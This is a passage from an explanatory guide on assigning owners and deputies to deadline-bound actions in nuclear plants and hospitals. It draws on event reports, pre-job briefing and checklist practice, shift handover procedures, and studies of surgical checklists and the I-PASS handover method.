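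The operator for the next shift found the problem at about 14:55, while inspecting the control panels before taking over. Nobody had assigned him the deadline, but he knew the rule, looked at the switches and had not spent the day assuming that someone else was handling them. Having a single owner would not have helped if that owner had been the control room engineer, who was sure that everything was under control.

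Having more people watch an action does not always make it safer. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure, because each guard may leave the work to the others, one mistake may affect all of them, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. The crew on 4 June had the first problem, or something close to it, as two supervisors knew the limit and neither checked that anybody was timing it.

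### Both arguments against the two cases

The August case at LaSalle passes Rickover's test because the inspectors and everyone else in the control room could identify the person who should have given the order. The deadline still passed. The Robinson case also passes, since the foreman knew immediately which man to question. In both cases, a clear assignment made the failure easy to explain afterwards but did not bring help in time.

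Relying on several people to watch the time limit worked no better in the August purge. Four people knew the limit at the start, and at least two of them were on duty when it expired. The shift engineer had discussed it an hour and a half before then. As far as the records show, he had no task that required him to check the valves after 08:00, and he could reasonably have believed that his colleague had given the order.

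The fresh look that ended the June episode didn't help in August either, because the Sunday crew took over before the limit expired, when the valve was still allowed to be open. An operator who checked the panel then would have seen nothing wrong. To recognise the problem in advance, he would have needed to know when the purge had started, which was missing from the logs.

At Robinson there was no crew to share the watch. The report attributes the discovery to an unnamed operator's observation, so someone outside the patrol did notice, but not until 05:30.

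Two failures are not enough to show which arrangement fails less often, because plants do not file reports when an owner remembers. But both failures show a need that is missing from both arguments. Each action needed a deputy with a specific task at a set time, so that if the owner said nothing, the deputy would ask about it.

### What a deputy does

At LaSalle the shift engineer was the obvious candidate for deputy because he was on duty, knew the limit and had the authority to stop the purge. If the plan had required him to ask the reactor operator at 08:10 whether the valves were closed, he would have found them open with 25 minutes to spare.

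The time matters because a general request to "keep an eye on it" would bring back the bystander problem. The deputy should have a separate task that nobody else is doing. The owner stops the purge by 08:00, and the deputy checks at 08:10 whether or not the owner has reported back.

The owner and deputy should also be unlikely to fail for the same reason. Two people in the same meeting can both miss an 08:00 deadline, and two people who rely on the same log will both be unaware of the deadline if nobody entered it. If the owner is patrolling alone, the deputy should be somewhere else and should expect to hear from the owner. A second check considerably lowers the chance of a missed deadline, but the size of the reduction depends on how independent the two people are.

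Only some of LaSalle's remedies after August made someone responsible for tracking time limits. Farrar (1984) lists the remedies for the NRC in *Response to Inspection Report*. The company put an alarm clock on the control room engineer's desk and displayed all running time limits on an easel in the control room. It changed its procedures to require operators to log each time limit. It also added a person to the control room whose main job was to watch the time limits.

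The alarm clock is cheap and directly addresses forgetting if somebody sets it, but it wouldn't have helped a sick patrolman. The easel is better suited to a shared watch because it gives the whole crew the information that the reactor operator lacked in June. The extra person came closest to a deputy but worked only weekday day shifts, when the plant was busiest, and the missed deadline fell on a Sunday. Weekday cover helps when heavy work causes the lapse, but the inspectors had found no significant plant activity that might have distracted the crew.

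The plant's first *Licensee Event Report* (1984) on the bypassed leak detectors shows that, by 28 June, the plant had already coached the control room engineer involved and written to all shift engineers and control room engineers about time limits during tests. The letter did not prevent the overrun during the August purge, which was not a test. In the revised report, dated 13 September, the plant also promised to research an efficient way to track time limits. The promise had a tracking number but no owner or due date.

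### Six tests of a real owner

A supervisor can check six things before relying on a name in a register, since the entry shows only that someone typed it there. The table applies these checks to the engineer at LaSalle in August and the contractor at Robinson.

| Test | What to ask | LaSalle | Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Can the owner state the action, the deadline and the proof of completion? | Yes, at 07:00 | He had received instructions on the patrols before |
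| Accepted | Has the owner said that the action is theirs? | Yes, to the shift engineer | Not recorded |
| Has authority | Can the owner order the work, or call someone who can? | Yes, to stop the purge, but management had ruled out cold shutdown | He could walk the rounds but needed the foreman to replace him |
| Has time | What else must the owner do before the deadline? | Apparently; inspectors found no significant plant activity, though the company said he became distracted | Apparently, since patrolling was his assignment |
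| Can be reached | Can others contact the owner right up to the deadline? | Yes | No contact recorded for four and a half hours |
| Has a deputy | Who acts if the owner does not, and what will prompt them? | Nobody | Nobody |

LaSalle's engineer passes most of these tests and fails the last. That is why the assignment looked sound to everyone at 07:00.

An owner needs to accept an action explicitly, because someone who hasn't objected may be on leave and not know about it. The owner's authority also needs checking, because managers often ask a junior employee to chase an action when that employee cannot release a spare part or stop a job. A junior owner can still succeed if they know whom to call and that person will answer.

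Fire patrols have the strictest rule on the owner's time. The *Fire Watch Checklist* (2021) from the City of Round Rock, Texas, requires a round at least every 30 minutes and forbids the person on watch to have any other duties. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette also requires people with no other duties, and it requires each building to define the exact route and give whoever walks it instructions and full details of the route. Most owners can't work under such a rule. A maintenance supervisor, for example, may have a dozen open actions. For most owners, it is enough to ask whether another duty, such as a shift meeting at 07:45, could conflict with the deadline.

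A person who passes all six tests can fall ill an hour later, so the supervisor should repeat the tests when anything changes, and at least when the owner changes.

#### A defective assignment and a sound one

An instruction for the LaSalle purge might have read:

> Operations to stop the drywell purge before the time limit expires.

The assignment names a department and leaves each shift to work out when the limit expires, even though it sounds definite. Nobody has accepted it or will check it, and a new operator could read it at 07:00 without realising that 95 minutes remained.

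A sound version is a few lines longer. The names and acceptance times here are invented, but the deadlines are real.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Stop the drywell purge and close the purge valves |
| Clock started | Saturday 11 August, 08:35 |
| Deadline | Sunday 12 August, 08:35 |
| Internal deadline | Sunday, 08:00 |
| Owner | Control room engineer on duty. Sunday morning: Hayes, accepted 06:55 |
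| Deputy | Shift engineer on duty. Sunday morning: Reilly, accepted 06:55 |
| Deputy's check | At 08:10, ask the reactor operator whether the valves are closed. If not, order them closed |
| Proof of completion | Reactor operator sees on the panel that the valves are closed and logs the time |
| Escalation | If a valve will not close, Reilly calls the operating engineer at once |

If Hayes forgets, Reilly asks at 08:10. If Reilly has gone home sick, the replacement can learn about the check from the entry for the post, although somebody still has to hand the check over. If both Hayes and Reilly forget, the reactor operator can see the deadline on the register and speak up.

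A plant with hundreds of open actions cannot arrange a timed check by a second person for each one. An overdue repair to a corridor light needs only an owner and a date. The timed check is worthwhile when the deadline is short or missing it would be serious, and when the owner works alone.

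## Pre-job briefings and checklists

Work on an action in the register usually follows a procedure with dozens of steps, and the worker can reach the step with the deadline without recognising it. A pre-job briefing identifies that step before work starts, and a checklist reminds the worker of it when it is due. In May 2016, the Davis-Besse plant's procedure included the right step and an operator reached it in time, but the plant still exceeded the limit.

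### Davis-Besse, May 2016

The plant was restarting after refuelling. Its anticipatory reactor trip system shuts the reactor down as soon as the main turbine stops or the main feedwater pumps fail, which limits the pressure surge that follows. Operators may bypass the turbine part of the system at low power, but above 45% power the technical specifications require at least three of its four channels to work. The deadline for having three channels working was therefore 45% power, and the crew controlled how fast the plant approached that level.

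FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's *Plant Startup with Anticipatory Reactor Trip System in Main Turbine Bypass* (2016) traces the problem to the outage. The plant had installed new control rod equipment, and the temporary procedure for testing it lacked specific instructions for restoring the trip system after staff put all four channels in bypass. The remaining safeguard was step 4.6.5 of the power operations procedure, which required an operator to verify that the system was enabled before the reactor reached 45% power. All four channels were still in bypass when the reactor operator made this check at about 40%. The operator had not looked through the procedure beforehand and did not fully read or understand the step.

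The reactor reached 45% at about 04:58 on 10 May. At 05:28, with power at about 53%, somebody reviewing the control room alarms noticed that the bypass light was on. The crew had returned the switches to normal by 05:52, about 54 minutes after the reactor crossed the limit. The company judged the safety significance very low because the plant's accident analysis does not rely on the system and operators could have shut the reactor down by hand.

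The company gave poor teamwork as the root cause. Operators had assumed that a startup procedure would restore the system, and they did not find out why the system was in bypass or get anyone to challenge their assumption. Afterwards the company ordered pairs of staff to walk along all the control room panels periodically, planned clearer instructions for the switches, and told each crew to document at least one example of questioning an assumption and one of speaking up. It admitted that, because the cause was crew behavior, these measures might not prevent every future lapse in teamwork.

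The company sent that admission to the NRC on 11 July, eleven days after the plant's staff had declared a disconnected level instrument operable. The order for paired walks was already in force by then. One later failure does not show that the order was useless, but having a second person check the panel helps little when operators see a faulty reading and record it as acceptable.

### What a briefing covers

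Callaway Energy Center's *Nuclear Professional & Standards Handbook*, the pocket guide for staff at a nuclear plant in Missouri, calls for a briefing before every job and a written briefing form before every high-risk one. Most plants hold longer briefings for riskier jobs. According to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a routine job may need only a few words, while a complex, rarely performed job needs a scripted briefing held well in advance and led by a member of plant management. For ordinary work, the supervisor who will direct the job is the natural person to lead the briefing.

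The Department of Energy's human performance handbook gives crews five prompts, with the initials SAFER:

1. Summarise the critical steps, meaning the actions that would do serious or irreversible harm if somebody got them wrong.
2. Anticipate the errors people could make at each of those steps.
3. Foresee the likely and the worst consequences.
4. Evaluate the controls that would prevent or catch each error.
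5. Review what went wrong on similar jobs.

This discussion needs preparation. In EFCOG's *Task Preview*, a best-practice sheet from the contractors who run the department's sites, workers read the procedure and hazard analysis during planning and may also walk through the work area. They then bring the results to the briefing. The Davis-Besse operator had skipped this preview.

SAFER is good for finding dangerous steps but has no prompt for deadlines or handovers. The one-page *Pre-job Brief Checklist* covers both. It has spaces for the briefing leader's name, the work the team will receive from and pass on to others, the critical times in the job, and the planned breaks around them. The table combines the three sources and applies them, with hindsight, to the startup at Davis-Besse.

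| Item | What the crew agrees | For the startup |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Who runs the briefing and can postpone the job | The unit supervisor |
| Task | What the job is and which procedure controls it | Raise power using the power operations procedure |
| Critical steps | Which actions do serious harm if somebody gets them wrong or leaves them out | Enabling the trip system |
| Roles | Who does each step, and whether they are qualified | One operator sets the bypass switches while another controls power |
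| Handovers in | What state earlier work has left the equipment in | Outage testing left all four channels in bypass |
| Handovers out | Who takes over any unfinished step | The relief operator, if the shift ends before the system is enabled |
| Time limits | What must happen by when, and where the crew will pause | System enabled before 45% power, with a pause at 40% |
| Likely error | What is most likely to go wrong | Assuming that another procedure restores the channels |
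| Stop conditions | When to stop and call the supervisor | A switch will not move, or the bypass light stays on |
| Experience | What has gone wrong before | No similar report from this plant in three years, so ask about other plants |

The crucial step is easier to identify in hindsight than before a startup, which has hundreds of steps. A leader who calls them all critical doesn't help the crew. A workable rule is to name every step with a legal limit or a deadline, since the technical specifications already identify those. The row for incoming work would probably have been the most useful on 10 May, because somebody would have had to find out how the test team had left the channels.

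A leader who does all the talking can't tell whether anyone has understood. Callaway Energy Center expects everyone at the briefing to take part and to acknowledge their own duties, the critical steps and the conditions for ending the job. Before the work can start, an operations supervisor also asks the crew what error is most likely and what they will do if something unexpected happens. Each worker then spends about two minutes at the work site checking the equipment and the surroundings, and repeats this after any interruption. Interruptions were among the main reasons pilots forgot steps they knew well, so a fixed routine for restarting work is worthwhile.

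A deadline can also arise mid-shift, when nobody has time for a meeting. US control rooms then use what the NRC manual calls a crew update, in which one person announces an important fact to everybody without inviting discussion. For example, someone might announce, "The drywell purge started at 08:35 and must stop by 08:35 tomorrow."

### Giving somebody the timed action

Nuclear crews give instructions by three-way communication. The sender states the instruction, the receiver repeats it back, and the sender confirms that the receiver has it right. At Callaway Energy Center, the receiver summarizes the instruction to show that they understand it, and the sender answers "correct" or "wrong".

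For the startup, the supervisor might have said: "Owens, you own the turbine trip system. When we pause at 40%, put all four bypass switches in normal, check that the bypass light has gone out and report to me. We stay at 40% until you do. If the light stays on, stop and call me." Owens would have replied: "I own the turbine trip system. At 40% I set four switches to normal and check that the light is out. Power stays at 40% until I've reported to you." The supervisor would have said "Correct". If Owens had said 45%, the supervisor would have said "Wrong" and repeated the instruction.

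The instruction contains the owner's name, the action, the limit, the proof of completion and what to do if something goes wrong. Owens accepts the action in the first sentence of the reply. Without that sentence, the reply would show only that Owens had heard the instruction. If there is a deputy, the deputy should repeat back the separate check in the same way.

Repeating an instruction catches mishearing and some misunderstanding. It cannot catch an instruction that was already wrong, and it doesn't help people remember to act later. The engineer at LaSalle had confirmed his order aloud an hour before he forgot to give it. The owner also needs a reminder at the point of work.

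### Designing the checklist

Place-keeping means marking each step of a procedure so that the worker always knows which steps are complete. The NRC manual and Callaway Energy Center both describe a method in which the worker circles the step number, reads the step, does it and then draws a slash through the circle. A circle with no slash shows a step that somebody has started but not finished. A Callaway worker who has to leave partway through draws a line under the last completed step and writes "STOPPED" with a name, date and time. The next worker writes "CONTINUED" with the same details. Workers who discuss their place in the procedure face to face at the job may skip these marks.

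A worker must not be able to skip a timed step unnoticed. At Callaway, anyone may mark a step "not applicable" when the instructions offer a choice or state a condition the plant does not meet. A supervisor must approve any other omission and make sure it is explained in writing.

#### Read-and-do and do-and-confirm

Checklist designers, particularly in aviation, distinguish two ways of using a checklist. In read-and-do, the worker reads a step, does it, marks it and only then reads the next one. In do-and-confirm, people work from memory and experience, then pause and check the list for anything they missed.

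Callaway's rules for written instructions make a similar distinction. Technical instructions are for "continuous use", meaning read-and-do, unless somebody has classified them otherwise. Under "reference use", the worker first reads a whole section, may then carry out several steps in order, and marks them during a review afterwards. This resembles do-and-confirm, except that the worker must read the text beforehand and have it at the work site.

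Read-and-do suits unfamiliar work and work in which the order matters. It is slow and suits surgery badly, because a surgeon cannot read each step from a page while operating. Do-and-confirm is quicker but works only if somebody has done the action before the pause. At Davis-Besse the operator had to verify that the trip system was enabled, but no earlier step clearly included enabling it. The word "verify" encourages the reader to assume that this has already been done. For an action with a deadline, the checklist should include both the action and its confirmation.

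#### The hold point

A hold point is a step where work must stop until a named person approves continuing. When an action has a deadline, the hold point should come early enough to leave time to fix any problems found there.

The check at Davis-Besse came at about 40% power and the limit was 45%, which sounds like a comfortable gap. But power rose from 45% to 53% in the half-hour before the discovery, or about 16 percentage points an hour. At that rate the reactor would have taken about 19 minutes to get from 40% to 45%. When the crew did discover the problem, they needed 24 minutes to correct it. By the margin formula used for operator actions:

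margin = 19 − 24 = −5 minutes

These are rough figures, and a crew under pressure might have set the switches faster. But an operator who had read step 4.6.5 correctly could have found the fault at 40% and still been too late if power had kept rising. With a hold at 40%, the crew would have had as long as it needed. When the deadline is an event that the crew controls, such as a power level or a product release, a hold point lets the crew postpone it. A deadline such as 08:35 on Sunday can't be postponed, so the check has to leave at least enough time for a repair.

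#### A worked example

The original step, in the company's summary, was to verify that the system "is enabled prior to reaching 45 percent power". An invented replacement might look like this:

| Step | Action | What the operator records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop raising power at 40% | Power level, time, initials |
| 2 | Turn the channel 1 bypass switch to normal | Position seen, time, initials |
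| 3 | Turn the channel 2 bypass switch to normal | Position seen, time, initials |
| 4 | Turn the channel 3 bypass switch to normal | Position seen, time, initials |
| 5 | Turn the channel 4 bypass switch to normal | Position seen, time, initials |
| 6 | Look at the bypass alarm light | On or off, time, initials |
| 7 | Hold point: the unit supervisor looks at the switches and the light, then allows power to rise | Supervisor's signature and time |

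A person can tick "system enabled" on a checklist without looking at anything. Writing down the position of each switch is harder to do from memory, though a careless or dishonest operator could still do so. Recording the time of each entry is useful later, because six entries all timed at 04:40 suggest that somebody filled in the sheet in one go.

### Evidence from surgery

Surgeons have studied checklists in far larger samples than any power plant could supply. The best-known, from the World Health Organization, has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Under one timed item, the patient should receive antibiotics to prevent infection no more than 60 minutes before the incision.

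Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, 3,733 of them before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 after. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share who received their antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%. The share who received all six of the safety measures tracked, including the antibiotics, rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so more than four in ten patients still missed at least one.

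The study had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. The results are also for a whole programme, of which the checklist was one part. Each hospital had a local leader and the backing of its management, the researchers told the local leaders where care had fallen short in the first phase, and staff had lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The programme also introduced formal team briefings, which none of the eight hospitals had held before, and brought the attention of an international research team.

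From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, which made it possible to test checklists under ordinary conditions. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, excluding the three months on either side of adoption. Across 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 procedures, deaths within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the data rule out anything like the halving in the earlier study but are compatible with a modest benefit.

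| Setting | Design | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | Before and after, no comparison group | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| 101 Ontario hospitals | Before and after, no comparison group | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Two Norwegian hospitals | Randomised order of introduction | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 11.5% |

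Part of the gap comes from differences in the patients and in how complications were recorded. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day cases and a fifth were eye operations, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Ontario's complication data came from administrative records, whereas the eight hospitals had trained data collectors looking for complications.

In an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape offered another explanation, that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations, but typically a member of the hospital's own staff decided whether a team had completed it, and nobody watched the teams to check. Leape's explanation is plausible, but lack of training alone cannot account for the problem, because 97 of the 101 hospitals had run a special programme or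 course. A 2016 review, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, also covers an American study of 6,935 patients in which staff had team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths there did not fall, although infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%.

Later studies with better comparisons mostly favour the checklist. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in random order to five surgical specialties at the two Norwegian hospitals, with those still waiting serving as controls. Complications fell by about two-fifths. In a further 2019 analysis, they found that where teams used all three parts of the checklist, the share of patients given antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and infections fell by about half. This supports Leape's view that the benefit depends on how much of the checklist teams actually use.

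Scotland introduced the WHO surgical checklist as part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. This difference makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but the programme included other measures, so the checklist's share of the fall is unknown.

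The studies give good reason to think that a checklist helps when a team goes through it properly, but little reason to expect any benefit from simply ordering teams to use one.

#### Nuclear and industrial work

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of pre-job briefings in nuclear plants. The nearest industrial evidence comes from Danish building sites, where Pete Kines and colleagues (2010) coached the foremen of two work groups to include safety in their daily conversations with workers and compared them with three uncoached groups. Over 42 weeks, observers' scores for safe conditions rose by 7% and 12% in the coached groups and did not change significantly in the others. The study covered only five groups, and observers scored physical conditions such as railings and walkways, not whether people met deadlines. The foremen also received feedback every two weeks, which most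 briefing leaders never get.

### The ritual objection

Critics say that briefings and checklists turn into ritual, with people reciting the words and signing the boxes while thinking about something else. Good evidence supports them. In 2012 Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist. On average the teams carried out 4 of its 13 items, and no team carried out all of them.

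In a test published in 2021, surgeons at a German children's hospital deliberately got a detail wrong, such as the patient's name or the side of the operation, while leading the pause before the incision in 120 randomly chosen cases. Their colleagues noticed and spoke up in just over half. The pause caught many errors that might otherwise have gone through, but a team that was listening should have caught nearly all of them. *Surgical safety checklist* (Tartaglia and Matos, 2022) cites the test as proof that poor implementation reduces the checklist's benefit.

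The NRC manual warns inspectors that safety does not come from "mindlessly using human performance tools", and that the tools don't help if workers do not understand their equipment. This applies to Davis-Besse, where the operator reached the step in the procedure and made the check without understanding it.

*Obstacles to using the safe surgery checklist* points out that the actions on the list protect the patient and the list only makes them more likely, which is an argument against counting completed forms. Ticking the box does not make up for giving an antibiotic late, for example. The same article advises reserving checklists for simple, linear tasks that matter greatly to safety, because they can add to the confusion on complicated work. Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, the press release for the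 2009 study, likewise recommends short and extremely simple lists that users have tested in real work.

Researchers have not compared methods of keeping briefings and checklists useful, so the following advice rests on the failures above and on what plants do already:

- Save the full briefing for risky or unfamiliar jobs. Crews who sit through ten pages before changing a light bulb learn to stop listening.
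- Let the owner of the timed action explain it to the group, and have the leader ask questions that nobody can answer with yes or no.
- Ask for a reading or a switch position instead of a tick.
- Remove an item when the reason for it has gone. Organisations add items after every incident and rarely take any away.
- Judge the conversation as well as the form. Hospitals can use a rating scale called WHOBARS, which *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes, to score how staff behave while they go through the surgical checklist.

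People brief better when a manager is in the room, which makes observation less reliable. An easier test is to ask the owner of a timed action, an hour after the briefing, for the limit, the proof of completion and the deputy's name. An owner who can't recall them should at least know where to find them.

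## Handing the action to the next shift

A pre-job briefing reaches only the people who attend it. If the action is still open when their shift ends, they have to tell the relief crew the deadline and the remaining work, and someone on that crew has to become the owner. Crews often do only one of these. A relief operator can know all about a broken pump without realising that he is now responsible for getting it repaired, or he can sign for a list of actions he doesn't understand.

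### A nuclear handover, step by step

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Operations Turnover* (1993) describes a full procedure for the contractors who run the department's nuclear sites. In order, the steps are:

1. From the start of the shift, the operator on duty records anything the next person will need in the logs, on the status boards and on a handover checklist.
2. Just before the change, the operator makes sure the checklist is current and gives it to the relief.
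3. The relief reads the logs, going back to the last shift he or she worked.
4. The two walk through the station together, looking at switch positions, alarm lights, warning tags and equipment out of service. The relief asks about anything unfamiliar.
5. They discuss unusual events, unfinished work and work planned for the coming shift. They do this at the station and while the plant is stable.
6. The outgoing operator judges whether the relief is alert and understands the condition of the plant, and tells the relief when satisfied.
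7. The relief states that he or she is taking responsibility and signs the log. Only then does the outgoing operator leave.
8. A supervisor briefs the whole shift on the state of the plant, equipment problems and planned work. Some sites hold this briefing before the individual handovers.

The relief can catch at one step what was missed at another. During the walk-through, the relief may notice a switch in an odd position that nobody wrote down, but can't see when a time limit began. The relief needs the log for that, and LaSalle's operators had not logged the start of the purge. In the conversation, the relief can ask why something is the way it is.

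The department suggests deciding what belongs on the checklist by asking what could go wrong if somebody forgot to hand the item over. Its suggested items include the operating limits in force with their time limits, and the times when chemistry samples and other planned actions are due. But the sample form at the back of the guide has no line for any of these. The relief ticks a box to confirm reading the "Operational Limits Action Log" and must find the deadlines there. A site that copies the form should add a row for each open deadline, showing the owner and the time left.

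The same principles apply to people who don't work shifts. The U.S. Department of Energy points out that when an office worker falls ill or goes on holiday, a stand-in needs to know the state of the work. This could happen to an engineer with a 60-day report to finish. The engineer and the stand-in may never meet, so the written notes have to be as clear as a conversation.

### When ownership passes

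Ownership passes when the relief says they have taken it. Until then, the outgoing operator owns every open action, including any whose deadline falls during the conversation. The log entry records the time of the transfer, so anyone can later see who owned an action at a given time.

On 3 June 1992, nobody was in charge of the control room at the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey for a few minutes because two people each thought the other was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (Information Notice No. 95-23, 1995) describes the case. The senior shift supervisor handed the control room to another supervisor and went to a meeting. The second supervisor later left to look at an equipment problem, believing he had handed over to the shift technical advisor, who also held a senior operator's licence. The advisor believed the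 handover had not happened yet and went back to an office outside the control room. They left by different exits, each thinking the other was staying. The reactor operators noticed and paged the advisor, who returned within three minutes.

Misunderstandings of this kind can leave an action with two owners or with none. Two owners may give the same order twice, but they usually notice soon, whereas an action with no owner has nobody placed to notice the mistake. If the outgoing person has to hear the relief accept before leaving, a misunderstanding is more likely to produce two owners, which is the safer mistake. Under this rule, the supervisor at Hope Creek would have stayed until he heard the advisor say "I have the control room."

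Hope Creek recovered quickly because the reactor operators could see that both men had left, but an overdue repair with no owner is much harder to notice.

A new owner can accept a duty and still forget it. At the Byron plant in Illinois, in October 1993, a shift foreman who did not normally work in the control room relieved the engineer in charge, who was leaving for a routine tour of the plant. The foreman then left to investigate an equipment problem. One of the two reactors was at full power, and for about 22 minutes no senior operator was in the room. The reactor operators realised this only when a colleague called and asked for the engineer. The foreman's duty to stay in the room conflicted with his habit of going to look at faults. Some plants have since fitted clips or bands to operators' security cards to remind them not to walk out.

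For a short mid-shift relief like this one, the U.S. Department of Energy wants the supervisor to know the reason for the relief and how long it will last, and to check that the stand-in is qualified. The handover can be shorter than at a shift change if the stand-in knows the station well, but it still needs the spoken acceptance and the log entry.

Either person can stop a handover. An outgoing operator who thinks the relief operator is unfit keeps the duty and calls a supervisor at once. A relief operator who sees that there isn't enough time left to finish the work should say so before accepting, because the outgoing owner is still there and may know how to get help. Keeping a tired operator on after twelve hours is also risky, so the supervisor has to find another owner quickly.

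### The fire watch that ended with the shift

In September 1978, a fire watch at the Rancho Seco plant in California stopped by mistake after a shift change and did not resume for about four hours, while the reactor was at full power. According to the plant's *Licensee Event Report* (1978), the technical specifications called for a continual watch, but the day and evening security staff misunderstood each other about its status. Staff resumed the watch after an operator noticed that it had stopped, and the plant told security personnel to log fire watch requirements clearly and concisely.

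A watch can easily lapse at handover because nothing visible marks its end. When mechanics finish a repair, the equipment works again, but a guard leaves at the end of a shift whether or not the watch is over. The handover entry therefore needs to state what ends the watch and who may end it, such as "Continues until the fire door is repaired and the shift supervisor cancels the watch in the log."

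Rancho Seco's remedy works only if the next crew reads the record. A guard on a continual watch can also stay at the post until the relief arrives. If nobody comes, the guard calls the supervisor, who learns of the misunderstanding within minutes.

### I-PASS

Doctors hand over more often than most nuclear operators and have studied handovers more closely. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* identifies the start of the night shift as especially risky. The night doctor has more patients than the day doctor, doesn't know most of them and has fewer senior colleagues to ask.

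I-PASS is a structure for these conversations, named after its five items. The patient in this example is invented.

| Item | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How worried the next doctor should be | "Not in danger now, but could get worse tonight" |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is here, what has happened since and the current plan | "Six-year-old, admitted yesterday with asthma. Improving on an inhaler every two hours" |
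| Action list | What to do, by when and who will do it | "You check her blood test at 22:00 and examine her again at midnight" |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do if it does | "If she needs the inhaler every hour, call intensive care" |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver's summary, questions and restatement of the main actions | "She's improving but could get worse. I check the blood test at 22:00 and see her at midnight" |

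For a task with a deadline, the action list matters most. "Follow up the blood test" tells the night doctor what to do but not when, and a nurse who overhears it may not know which doctor will do it. If the instruction includes a time and an owner, another person can check at 22:15 whether it was done.

The receiver's summary lets the outgoing doctor hear what is missing. In the example, the night doctor's summary leaves out the contingency plan, so the day doctor should repeat the plan. As in a pre-job briefing, repeating the action counts as acceptance only if the receiver also claims it, which the night doctor does by saying "I check." For an action on a register, the receiver should say "I own it."

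#### Starmer and colleagues, 2014

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. They recorded errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then recorded errors for another six. Each hospital's two recording periods covered the same months of the year, because illnesses and trainee doctors' experience vary with the season. The hospitals started in three waves between January 2011 and May 2013.

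The trainee doctors (residents) learned a mnemonic, attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and could take a computer course. Senior doctors watched their handovers and gave them feedback. The hospitals put up posters and built the I-PASS format into their electronic or word-processed handover documents.

Research nurses used patient records, incident reports and reports from staff to look for errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

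| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that staff could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that staff could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 (not significant) |
| Errors of diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 (not significant) |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Handover conversations took about as long as before, going from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient. Recorded sessions covered 11 patients on average, so a whole handover lasted just under half an hour.

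The study had no comparison hospitals, so something else that changed over the same period could explain part of the fall. Starmer and colleagues reasonably argue that if patients had simply become easier to treat, unpreventable harm should have fallen too, and it barely changed. Handovers also improved as error rates fell. But the nurses who collected the incidents knew which period they were in, and the two doctors classifying an incident initially agreed only about 70% of the time.

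Error rates fell significantly at six hospitals but did not change significantly at the other three, although handovers improved there too. One hospital accounted for a large share of the overall reduction, with its rate falling from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions. Across the other eight, the rate fell by about 17%. The programme did not clearly reduce medication errors, which made up nearly half of all errors at the start.

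The study also provides little evidence about deadlines. Evaluators gave credit for an action list if the document contained clear to-do items or a statement that there was nothing to do, even without a time or an owner. Written action lists improved significantly at five of the nine hospitals, while the receiver's summary improved at all nine. Since the hospitals introduced everything together, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from either.

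#### Later studies

In 2023 Starmer and colleagues reported on 32 more hospitals, covering adults as well as children. Reported harm linked to handovers fell by about 47%. That figure is less reliable than the earlier ones because residents reported the harm themselves, and those who have just been trained may judge their handovers more kindly.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) followed a programme at more than one hospital for 18 months and examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of the nine items tracked were still notably better at the end. Readmissions and complications such as urinary infections did not change significantly, so better documents don't automatically produce healthier patients. The programme may still have been useful, because these outcomes are rare or have many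 causes other than a poor handover.

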